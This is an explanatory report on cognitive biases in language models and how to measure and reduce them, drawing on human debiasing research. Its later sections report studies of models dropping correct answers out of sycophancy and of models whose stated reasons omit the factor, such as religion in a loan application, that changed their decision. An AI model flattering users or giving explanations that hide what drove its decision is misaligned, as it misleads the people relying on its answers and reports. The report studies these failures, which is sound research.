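Giving a model 50 problems 20 times each produces 1,000 answers, but these are less informative than answers to 1,000 different problems. If one problem has an odd phrase that misleads the model, all 20 runs of that problem will include the phrase. Repetition gives a more precise measure of how the model handles those 50 problems, but little information about how it would handle others.

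Suppose the true effect of a cue varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points, and repeated measurements on one problem vary with a standard deviation of 20. For m problems with k measurements each, the standard error of the average effect, its typical error from sampling, is

√(10² ÷ m + 20² ÷ (m × k))

With 50 problems measured 20 times each, the error is about 1.5 points. Treating the 1,000 measurements as independent would give 0.7, less than half the correct figure. Repeating the same 50 problems more times could never bring the error below 1.4, but measuring 1,000 problems once each would bring it to 0.7. This is why Kraishan's results are weak evidence even though they include thousands of responses.

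The test problem is usually the right unit of analysis. The team first averages all the answers to each problem, including answers to reworded versions of it, and then compares those averages. The individual answer is the right unit only when the team cares about one fixed prompt, for example when it wants to know how consistently a model answers a prompt that a hospital uses every day. For claims about a fine-tuning method, separate training runs also matter, because two runs on the same data can produce different models.

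### A protocol for a research team

1. Before collecting data, write down the bias, the norm, the main score and the smallest improvement that would be worth having.
2. Write new problems with and without the biasing cue, in several wordings. Ask someone else to check that nothing relevant differs between the versions.
3. Add similar problems on which the intuitive answer is right or the cue deserves weight.
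4. Divide the problems at random into a development set and a final test set, keeping rewordings of one problem together. Reserve some whole tasks and at least one type of bias for the final test.
5. Compare the unchanged model, the remedy and an active control: a neutral prompt of similar length, or a copy of the model fine-tuned on neutral data.
6. Run every version in a fresh context with the same settings. Repeat each one enough times to measure the scatter, but spend most of the budget on more problems.
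7. Report the shift caused by the cue, flips in both directions, accuracy on both kinds of problem, refusals, and scores on a test of general ability.
8. Compare the remedy directly with the control, using the problem as the unit. When testing several biases, divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests.
9. Repeat the final test on realistic documents, and again whenever the model or its training changes.

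## Warnings and instructions to be unbiased

A warning is the cheapest remedy in Fischhoff's classification, and the easiest to try on a language model, since a user can add one to any prompt. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke offered an explanation of why warnings so often fail in people. They were studying what they called mental contamination, in which a mental process that people are unaware of or cannot control leads them to a judgment they don't want. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, restate the conditions that people must meet to avoid it:

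1. They are aware that the bias has occurred.
2. They want to correct it.
3. They know its direction and size.
4. They have enough control over their response to make the correction.

People can learn from a warning that a bias exists and which direction it runs, but rarely how large it is. Someone who has watched the wheel of fortune stop at 65 and then estimated 45 percent may accept that the wheel raised the estimate, but still can't tell whether the answer would otherwise have been 40 or 25. Wilson and colleagues argue that people then rely on their own theories of how easily a number sways them, and these theories are often wrong.

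People warned about a bias may correct for it too little or too much. Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of forewarning studies, in which awareness removed the bias in some experiments, while in others people adjusted too little. Overcorrection is common in research on priming, where a recently encountered idea affects the next judgment. People who have just read words about a trait tend to see that trait in the next person they judge, but if they realise where the idea came from, they often overcorrect.

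### Warnings about hindsight and anchoring

In 1977 Fischhoff reported three experiments with about 320 people. Once people had the answer to a general-knowledge question, they exaggerated how much they had already known. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, researchers studying this hindsight bias briefed participants on it and urged them to avoid or compensate for it, but the participants could not, even though they had no personal stake in the results.

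The essay *Hindsight bias* describes a similar failure in a legal judgment. Participants had to decide whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. The instructions defined the city as negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10 percent. Of the participants who did not know whether a flood had happened, 76 percent thought it too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who knew it had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent. A third group also knew the outcome but was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 percent of that group found the city negligent. To correct this bias, people would have to estimate how likely the flood would have seemed beforehand, but knowing the outcome distorts that estimate.

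Wilson and colleagues tested warnings against anchoring in 408 psychology students. They asked how many physicians the local phone book listed, and analyzed only the answers of students who said they knew little about this. Students given no anchor gave a mean estimate of 219. The others first copied down an identification number of about 1,930, supposedly chosen at random, and said whether the number of physicians was higher or lower.

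Seven groups also received a warning that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers, and a request not to let this happen. The warnings differed in timing, specificity and whether they gave the direction of the effect, and one deliberately gave the wrong direction.

All the groups given an anchor made higher estimates than the group without one, and none of the warnings made a statistically reliable difference compared with giving no warning. The estimates varied widely, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but a full correction would have brought them down to around 219. Three groups that were correctly told before the comparison that large numbers raise estimates averaged 487, 539 and 501. The group that was wrongly told that large numbers lower estimates averaged 641, reliably more than those three. Another group averaged 745 before its warning. When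 its members then had a chance to revise their answers, they lowered them, but not by enough to correct the bias.

This fits Wilson and Brekke's account. People adjusted in whatever direction the warning gave but did not know how much to adjust. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustments could be a demand effect, though they doubt it because the answers were anonymous.

The warnings did not fully meet the condition of awareness either, because they persuaded students that anchors influence people in general but not that the anchor had influenced their own answers. Students who reported no influence still gave an average answer of 365. Lack of motivation did not explain the anchoring, since in a separate experiment with 58 students, the chance to win a restaurant dinner for the most accurate answer did not reduce it.

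### SoPro and AwaRe

Crowdsourcing researchers, who pay online workers for small tasks such as labelling texts, have tried to reduce bias by adding short passages to the instructions. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) adapts two of these additions into prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. SoPro, short for social projection, is a request for the answer that most people would give. AwaRe, short for awareness reminder, names the bias: "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias."

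Sumita and colleagues asked the models to choose the better of two answers to a question. They presented each pair twice, changing only the biasing cue, for a total of 12,000 judgments per bias. To test the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow a majority, they told the models in one version that most people preferred the first answer and in the other that most preferred the second. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model's choice followed the cue both times.

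| Biasing cue | Model | No reminder | SoPro | AwaRe | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated majority | GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 95.5 | 26.0 | 25 |
| Stated majority | GPT-4 | 21.4 | 25.5 | 14.2 | 25 |
| Position in the list | GPT-3.5 | 24.2 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 50 |
| Position in the list | GPT-4 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 50 |
| Label marking an answer as the model's own | GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 25 |
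| Label marking an answer as the model's own | GPT-4 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 25 |

SoPro made the bandwagon effect much worse in GPT-3.5, unsurprisingly, since the prompt asked for the majority's choice and the next lines stated it. AwaRe halved the effect in GPT-3.5 and cut it by a third in GPT-4. However, random answers would also have brought GPT-3.5 down to about 25 percent, and Sumita and colleagues scored consistency rather than whether the model picked the better answer.

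The AwaRe reminder had almost no effect on the total amount of order bias. With the reminder, GPT-4 chose the first position in both versions less often (4.3 percent of pairs instead of 6.2) but the last position more often (11.0 percent instead of 9.0).

The results for the remaining three biases add little support for AwaRe. AwaRe slightly increased GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers but removed most of GPT-4's smaller preference for them. It slightly reduced the change in GPT-3.5's choices when real model names replaced anonymous labels. Irrelevant details about the answers had almost no effect on either model's choices even without a reminder. Sumita and colleagues conclude that AwaRe reduces biases in general, but the only large improvement in their data is on the bandwagon effect.

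### The CogBias results

Huang and colleagues tested instructions on a wider range of problems. Their benchmark, LLM CogBias, combines four existing sets of test questions, one for each family of biases. They gave the questions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with and without a debiasing instruction, and averaged the results over the three models.

| Family | Debiasing instruction | Change in score (points out of 100) |
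|---|---|---|
| Judgment, such as anchoring and sunk costs | Think carefully, use only objective facts, weigh all options fairly | Accuracy −4.4 |
| Information processing, such as the order of two answers | Judge content only, because the order is random and irrelevant | Accuracy −1.1, position independence −0.9 |
| Social stereotypes | Use only the given facts, avoid stereotypes, say "Unknown" if unsure | Accuracy +5.9 |
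| Response, such as the order of options in an opinion question | Note that the options are in random order | Position independence +40.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that instructions work well for response biases and backfire for judgment biases, but the design of their comparison makes both results hard to interpret.

For response biases, they also shuffled the options in the condition with the instruction. Suppose a model always answers that living standards will "get better", wherever that option appears. If that option comes first in a fixed list of three, the model picks the first option every time and scores 0 for position independence. When the list is shuffled, the option comes first only a third of the time, and the same model scores 0.67. Shuffling alone can therefore raise the score by 67 points, so the gain of 40.5 points is not evidence that the instruction worked.

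For judgment biases, an answer counts as accurate if it matches the model's own answer to the same question with neither the biasing cue nor the instruction. Suppose a model estimates a 60 percent chance of success with or without the cue, and the instruction lowers both estimates to 50 percent. The cue has no effect, but the answer of 50 percent would count as wrong. Huang and colleagues would need to compare answers with and without the cue, keeping the instruction in both, to tell a stronger bias from a general change in the answers.

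The standard for an unbiased answer is also open to dispute. In one problem, a supply chain manager estimates how likely a company's new diagnostic equipment is to fail, and the biasing cue is that another firm's tool recently failed. That failure is somewhat relevant, so a model told to use only objective facts has no clear reason to ignore it.

The average for judgment biases also hides large differences between the 30 types of bias in the family. These are the two largest gains and the three largest losses:

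| Bias | Accuracy without instruction (%) | Accuracy with instruction (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control: overrating one's influence on events | 16.5 | 24.2 | +7.7 |
| In-group bias: favouring members of one's own group | 44.7 | 51.7 | +7.0 |
| Mental accounting: treating money differently depending on its source or purpose | 33.4 | 16.8 | −16.6 |
| Disposition effect: selling investments that have gained and keeping those that have lost | 82.4 | 62.8 | −19.6 |
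| Hyperbolic discounting: giving immediate rewards too much weight | 42.8 | 21.8 | −21.0 |

Each type has 100 pairs of problems per model. If all 300 results were independent, the gain for illusion of control would have a standard error of about 3 points. The largest gain among the 30 changes, 7.7 points, could be partly luck, but a loss of 21 points is too large to be explained that way. The instruction clearly changed the answers to the financial problems, though it is uncertain whether it made them more biased. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have interfered with shortcuts that work well on such problems. Anchoring is not among the five largest gains or losses, so its change was between a gain of 4.5 points and a loss of 11.6. These results give no sign that an instruction works much better on anchoring in models than warnings did in people.

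The gain of 5.9 points on the questions about social stereotypes is weak evidence that instructions reduce bias, because the instruction recommended saying "Unknown", which was the right answer to the ambiguous questions. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested several debiasing prompts on Llama, Falcon and Mistral models, and none reduced stereotyping consistently across models, tasks and social groups.

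### Obvious corrections

Wilson and Brekke's third condition may explain the pattern that Huang and colleagues report. An instruction might work when the correction is obvious, as with ignoring the order of a list, and fail when the reasoner has to work out how much to correct, as with an anchor. The human results fit this explanation, since warnings failed to remove either hindsight bias or anchoring, and neither has an obvious correction.

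The results from models mostly count against this explanation. Ignoring order is a very obvious correction, but AwaRe left order bias unchanged. In CogBias, the order of two answers determined the choice in 30 to 66 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, and telling the models to disregard position did not help. The only result that supports the explanation is the gain on response biases, which shuffling alone could have produced.

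The fourth condition, control over the response, may explain more. A statement that most people prefer one answer is a separate sentence, and a model can answer as if it were absent. Position is harder to set aside, because the model has to process one option before the other. This would explain why AwaRe worked on the bandwagon effect and not on order, but it is a conjecture based on a few results. The instruction in CogBias is some evidence against it, because it also raised accuracy on framing problems by 6.6 points, and nobody can set aside the wording of a problem while reading it.

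### Warnings written for each prompt

More detailed warnings have produced better results. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues (2026) took 937 yes-or-no questions and added to each a sentence favouring the wrong answer. The sentence presented that answer as the user's own opinion, the claim of a recent news article or the view of everyone else. The reasoning model QwQ identified the bias in each prompt and wrote a warning about it, which the researchers placed directly after the prompt.

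The warnings raised average accuracy in all five models tested. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.2 even did better than they had on the original questions, which had no biasing cue. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues take this as a sign of more careful reasoning, but overcorrection could also explain it. Each question had only two options and the suggested answer was always wrong, so a model that rejected every suggestion would score 100 percent.

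The warnings helped least when the user stated an opinion, a cue for sycophancy. QwQ was also worst at identifying this bias. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 0.12, compared with 0.91 for the news article and 1.00 for the majority view. It often classified prompts with a user's opinion as unbiased. This resembles a failure of Wilson and Brekke's first condition, since a warning is of little use if its author has not found the bias.

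Clearer instructions may help even without a warning. Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases and found that more specific prompts reduced bias by 14.9 percent at best.

Sumita, Huang, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and their colleagues tested warnings only on conventional models released in 2024 or earlier. QwQ is a reasoning model, but it only wrote the warnings. These results are therefore a poor guide to the reasoning models of late 2026. Such a model could use its chain of thought to work out one answer with the cue and another without it, then compare them to estimate the size of the bias. But the cue would still be in its context and might affect the second answer too.

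The misleading warning that Wilson and colleagues gave their students would be a useful test for these models. A developer could falsely tell a model that high anchors lower estimates and see whether it raises its answer. If it does, it is following the warning rather than correcting its own error.

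## Considering the opposite

When people consider the opposite, they write down reasons why their first judgment might be wrong, then judge with those reasons in mind. This spares them from guessing how far to adjust a biased answer, as they must when they are only given a warning. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer argue in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that people can use this method without knowing the size or direction of the distortion. They need only want an accurate answer and know that something may have distorted their judgment.

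The remedy is based on a theory about how people search their memories. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) divides answering a question into two stages. People first search for evidence until they settle on an answer, then review the evidence to decide how confident to be. If one answer looks attractive early on, they may favour it for the rest of the search and neglect the evidence against it during the review. Trying harder would only produce more evidence of the same kind, whereas asking for contrary reasons should change what people retrieve.

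### Reasons against an answer

Koriat and colleagues used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. They answered ten questions this way, and for ten more they first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer. Without listing reasons, the 68 people analysed were right 62.9 percent of the time but 72.0 percent confident on average, an overconfidence of 9.1 points. Listing reasons reduced this to 2.8 points. Confidence fell to 69.7 percent and accuracy rose to 66.9 percent, though the rise in accuracy could have been due to chance.

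A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Participants chose an answer and then wrote one supporting reason, one contrary reason or one of each.

| Reasons requested | Overconfidence without reasons (points) | Overconfidence with reasons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Contrary | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Both | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The match between confidence and accuracy improved reliably only when people wrote only contrary reasons. Extra effort is unlikely to explain this, because people who wrote both kinds of reason did more work and improved less. Their contrary reasons often just qualified the supporting ones. Contrary reasons were also hard to produce, and 11 of the 66 people asked for them wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

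One result from the first experiment fits the theory poorly. People were more confident in answers for which they had listed stronger supporting reasons, but their confidence was almost unrelated to the number and strength of the contrary reasons. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for contrary reasons lowers confidence in general. If so, people may have become more cautious overall instead of weighing the contrary reasons for each question. Fischhoff suspects that people also become more cautious when they practise with scoring rules.

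### Opinions and anchors

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared asking people to consider the opposite with telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, which they tend to do by whether it suits their existing view. The other examined how people test a first impression of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both experiments. A demand effect is unlikely to explain this, because the instruction to be fair made the researchers' aim more obvious.

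Warnings and prizes had both failed to reduce anchoring when Mussweiler and colleagues tried having people consider the opposite. They think anchors also work through a one-sided search. To decide whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, people consider whether it might cost exactly that. This brings expensive cars to mind, and thinking of those cars raises people's estimates.

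In one experiment, a researcher took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and dealers and asked whether a small dent was worth repairing. He told half of them he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and told the other half 5,000, then asked what they thought it was worth. Their average estimates were 2,520 and 3,563 marks, a gap of 1,043. When he asked for arguments against his price before asking for an estimate, the averages were 2,783 and 3,130 marks, a gap of 347.

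However, the researcher introduced the request for arguments by saying that a friend thought the price was too high, or too low. The other experts didn't hear this, so some of the shift could be a response to the friend's opinion. The counter-arguments also brought the experts' estimates closer to each other, but not clearly closer to the right price. An independent expert valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one, while the average estimate across both anchors was about 3,040 marks without counter-arguments and 2,960 with them.

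In the second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next German election, after seeing an anchor of 20 or 80 percent that they believed was random. Some listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none. Arguments for the event raised estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor the students had seen.

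This suggests that counter-arguments offset an anchor by moving estimates in the other direction, and that they can move them too far. Students who saw the high anchor but argued for a low probability gave estimates 0.26 standard deviations below the average. Those who saw the low anchor but argued for a high probability were 0.12 above it. The anchoring effect had reversed, although this could be chance because each group had about ten students. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite when there is no bias to correct may make an accurate judgment less accurate.

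### When contrary reasons are hard to find

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for more contrary reasons increased hindsight bias rather than reducing it further. In the study, 79 students read an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most were also told who had won, and some of these listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. The students who had been told the outcome then estimated how probable it would have seemed if they hadn't known it.

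| Condition | Average probability of the stated outcome (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome not given (students rated one side's chances) | 48.3 |
| Outcome given, no reasons listed | 58.2 |
| Outcome given, two contrary reasons | 54.3 |
| Outcome given, ten contrary reasons | 68.0 |

Asking students for ten reasons doubled the hindsight bias, from about 10 points to 20. Asking for two lowered it slightly, but the drop was not statistically reliable. Students found it much harder to list ten reasons than two, and those who reported more difficulty rated the outcome as more probable. Sanna and colleagues conclude that people treat the difficulty of imagining other outcomes as evidence that few were possible.

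In *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007) cite evidence against the idea that listing many reasons persuades people less than listing a few because the later reasons are weaker. In one experiment, some people listed arguments and others only read the lists. The readers found long lists more persuasive than short ones, but the people who had written them did not. The effect also occurs in experts. Professional market analysts became less optimistic about a company's plans after listing two ways the plans might fail, but not after trying to list twelve.

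People can overcorrect for hindsight bias when they have another explanation for why listing alternatives is hard. The day before the 2000 US presidential election, one group predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote by 4.7 points. After Gore conceded, they listed twelve ways he could have won. The researchers then remarked that only people who knew a lot about politics might manage this task, which let the group attribute the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. They then recalled predicting a lead of 7.5 points, whereas people who listed nothing showed the usual hindsight bias and recalled too small a lead.

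### What should carry over to a model

The effect on retrieval should carry over to language models. A model's weights can hold evidence that does not appear in its answer, and asking for contrary reasons makes that evidence more likely to appear in the text. The evidence is then part of the context and can influence the next answer.

The backfire effect is less likely to carry over to models, because they have no obvious counterpart to the feeling of effort. A model that has listed ten reasons then processes them as text, so it is more like a person reading someone else's list. Long lists should therefore change a model's judgment more than short ones, and the main danger should be overcorrection. This danger may be greater than in people, because a model can usually produce ten reasons on request, even if some are weak or false. The prediction could still fail if the model writes that it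 is running out of reasons, or if the later reasons are so poor that they make the case look weak. A developer could test the prediction by asking for two reasons in some runs and ten in others.

### "Could you be wrong?"

In *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025), the psychologist Thomas Hills reduced the exercise to a single follow-up question. He gave ChatGPT-4o three prompts that tend to produce flawed answers and replied to each answer with "Could you be wrong?"

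The first prompt, on social stereotypes, had the model assign words to Sara or John. It gave Sara the words about home and John the words about work. After the follow-up, it wrote that it had followed traditional gender roles and offered to revise the list. The second prompt was a medical question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that other researchers had made up. The model answered the question, but after the follow-up it said the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional. The third prompt was about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily when they have more options. The model mentioned the failed replications only after the follow-up.

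Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But he presents transcripts rather than controlled error rates. The transcripts show that a model can produce contrary evidence it left out at first, but not that the question makes answers more accurate, because Hills did not count how many answers it improved or made worse. All three examples started with a flawed answer, so a model that admitted error every time would have looked just as good. He also did not compare the question with a neutral follow-up such as "Tell me more", which might have brought up the failed replications too.

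### Controlled tests on anchoring

Controlled tests of related remedies have been less encouraging. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 forecasting questions, running each 30 times. For example, the models had to predict the temperature in Ottawa from last Sunday's figure, 68°F, and a hint, which was another person's guess of either 60°F or 76°F. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answers differed in the same direction as the hints. None of the remedies tested, which were chain of thought, an instruction to ignore the hint and a prompt to reflect, was enough to correct this.

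Lou and Sun recommend giving the model hints from several angles so that no single number dominates. This resembles considering the opposite, but the user has to find the contrary evidence instead of the model. Their test overstates the bias somewhat, because a forecaster may be right to use another person's guess or a recent stock price.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested newer models and also found no remedy that eliminated anchoring, although reasoning reduced it most. Asking a model for more output does not necessarily help either. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, models gave several estimates for each base-rate problem, and asking them to also weight each estimate by its likelihood raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. These results do not settle whether asking for contrary reasons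 would help, because a model asked to reflect or to weight several estimates can still repeat the case for its first answer.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

The main objection to Hills's question is that it expresses doubt as well as asking for evidence. Many models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the view a user expresses, so they may treat the question as disagreement and drop a correct answer.

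Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The user then asks "Could you be wrong?" after every answer.

| First answer | Right after the question | Wrong after the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Asking the question corrects 15 wrong answers but makes 10 right ones wrong, a net gain of 5. That gain could easily be chance, since McNemar's statistic is (15 − 10)² ÷ 25 = 1, well below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. At the same rates, the team would need about 400 questions to pass that threshold.

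The net gain also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

Here a is the initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers repaired and s is the share of right answers spoiled. In the example, r is 15 ÷ 30, or 50 percent, and s is 10 ÷ 70, or about 14 percent. If a model starts at 90 percent accuracy and has the same two rates, the question repairs 5 answers and spoils about 13, a net loss of 8. At these rates, the question breaks even at an initial accuracy of about 78 percent. A more accurate model therefore has to spoil a much smaller share of its right answers for the question to help.

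A net score doesn't show how many wrong answers an instruction corrected and how many right answers it spoiled. The instruction that Huang and colleagues tested raised accuracy on framing problems from 17.7 to 24.3 percent. It might have corrected 6.6 percent of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 24.3 percent and spoiled every answer that had been right.

A fair test must therefore ask the question after both right and wrong answers and count the changes in each direction. It should separately count replies such as "Yes, I could be wrong" that give no new answer. It should also record stated confidence, because the clearest benefit in people was better-calibrated confidence rather than more right answers. A model that keeps its answer but lowers its confidence from 95 to 75 percent may have improved.

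The test also needs other follow-ups for comparison. "Please answer again" would show how often answers change by chance, and "Why is your answer right?" would replicate the supporting-reason condition used by Koriat and colleagues. The team could also separate the effect of the contrary reasons from that of social pressure by placing the model's own contrary reasons in a fresh context, with no sign that a user doubts the answer. If the model keeps its correct answers there but drops them after "Could you be wrong?", sycophancy is the more likely cause. If it drops them in both cases, the contrary reasons are probably misleading it.

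## Seeing one's own bias

Considering the opposite takes effort, and people have little reason to do it if they think their judgment is already sound. The bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself, suggests that most people do think this.

### Measuring the blind spot

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated how strongly they showed each tendency and how strongly the average American did. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

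Stanford students may really be less biased than the average American, so a second class of 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. They still rated themselves as less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85 for their classmates, though the gap was smaller. But they rated themselves at least as prone as their classmates to three failings that people notice sooner or later: procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is the habit of underestimating how long a task will take.

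Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, turned the comparison into a standard test with 14 biases, each rated from 1 to 7:

blind spot score = average of (rating of the average American − rating of oneself)

Someone who rates the average American 5 and themselves 3 on every bias scores 2. The 661 American participants averaged 1.48, and only one scored reliably below zero. If typical Americans rated themselves and others accurately, their scores would average about zero, so the 1.48 average points to an error across the group. A high score does not prove that a particular person is wrong, because some people really are less biased than average.

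People also deny a bias they have just shown. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. After reading that most people do this, only 24 percent of the 79 accepted that their ratings had been too flattering, while 63 percent called them accurate and 13 percent too modest. The students whom Wilson and colleagues warned about anchoring reacted in much the same way.

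### Introspection and its rivals

The usual explanation is that people judge their own bias by introspection but judge other people's by behavior, since they cannot search anyone else's memory. When they search their own for biased thoughts, they find nothing, because most biases work outside awareness. In Rea's *Researchers Find Everyone Has a Bias Blind Spot* (2015), one of the researchers gives the example of doctors who accept gifts from drug companies. The doctors don't remember a gift affecting a prescription, so they deny that it did, but most agree that gifts unconsciously influence other doctors. Pronin (2007) adds a second cause of this blind spot, people's conviction that they see the world as it is, which implies that anyone who disagrees must be biased.

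Skill at making decisions may not reduce the bias blind spot. Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people tests of skills such as resisting framing effects and knowing the limits of their own knowledge. Their scores had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.14 with the size of their blind spot, though a sample of 100 could miss a modest link. In another sample, people with larger blind spots did slightly worse on the cognitive reflection test (a correlation of −0.23). People with larger blind spots also gave less weight to advice and benefited less from training against a different bias.

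*Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found blind spots for the classic biases that Tversky and Kahneman studied. If anything, people with higher cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots, and people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. The LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* corrects the misreading that abler people are therefore more biased in general.

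Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested three explanations for it on 1,057 people. One was that people with large blind spots really are less biased. People with higher cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments), but lower actual bias did not explain the link.

The introspection account had only slightly more support. In 2007, Pronin and Kugler found that people reported relying more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. In the new data, people reported relying more on behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. Reliance on introspection explained only about 1 percent of the variation in blind spots.

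Mandel and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the questionnaire produces much of the effect. Participants read that people show a certain tendency, then answer whether the average person shows it. They can agree by repeating what they have read, but the description doesn't state that they show the tendency themselves. As this account predicts, 74 percent of participants in the first experiment rated others above the middle of the scale, and 50 percent rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more.

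However, these results don't separate the explanations well. Any blind spot would put more ratings of others above the midpoint, and self-ratings might vary more simply because people know more about themselves. The questionnaire account also doesn't easily explain another experiment by Pronin and colleagues, in which pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence and one student in each pair received a high score, the other a low one. Students tended to think the test was valid if they had done well on it, and they saw more of this bias in their partner (4.30 on a seven-point scale) than in themselves (3.57). They had read only that "some people" show the bias, which applies equally to both partners. But this comparison used only 15 pairs, and the difference came mainly from high scorers judging low scorers.

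### Three abilities in a model

*Bias in bias recognition* points out that people may admit to being prone to a bias in general but deny it in a specific case. For a language model, it helps to separate three abilities: describing a bias in general, spotting it in a given text, and spotting it in the model's own answer.

Models are good at naming biases. In the automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues, a language model read 30 applications for each type of decision and proposed factors that might sway another model. It suggested gender and race, which researchers had already found by hand, as well as less obvious factors such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing.

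Language models spot some biases in a text more reliably than others. When QwQ wrote its warnings, it recognised appeals to a majority far more reliably than it recognised users' opinions. Models do better when they are told what to look for. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether a written chain of thought cited a particular factor as a reason for the decision. On 100 samples, the model they used in their search agreed with human annotators 84 percent of the time, and the two best models did so 90 percent of the time.

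The third ability is the one a model would need to correct itself, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Unverbalized biases

Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor an unverbalized bias if adding or removing it flips the model's decisions more often in one direction than the other, by McNemar's test, and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application does not.

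The search has five steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones, and a language model reads three from each group and proposes factors. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. The language model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it. Another model rejects factors whose versions differ in other ways, which removed 42 percent of the candidates.
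3. The tested model decides on the original applications, and the search drops any factor that it already cites in more than 30 percent of them.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of 20 applications from each group, then on twice as many at each later stage. The search drops factors that the model cites too often when its decision flips, or that have little chance of reaching significance.
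5. The search reports the factors that pass a significance threshold of 5 percent divided by the number of factors tested.

The tests checked whether a model's stated reasons reveal what influenced its decision. They covered hiring, loans and university admissions, with 1,336 to 2,500 applications for each. The seven models were Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the factors found were social.

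| Factor favoured | Decision | Models affected | Effect on acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | All three | All seven, each in at least one task | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | All three | Six, each in at least one task | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Good English | Loans | Both Gemma models, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
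| Formal tone | Loans | Both Gemma models | 3.3 and 4.4 |
| Ability in Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |

In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. When it rejected the application, it reasoned that the applicant's debts were too high for the income. When it approved the other version, it reasoned that good credit outweighed the same debts. Like the doctors who accept gifts, it gave plausible reasons that left out what had changed the decision, since neither explanation mentioned religion.

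A model can cite a factor and still be biased by it. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases partly because it commented on race and gender so often, sometimes as an argument for admitting a student.

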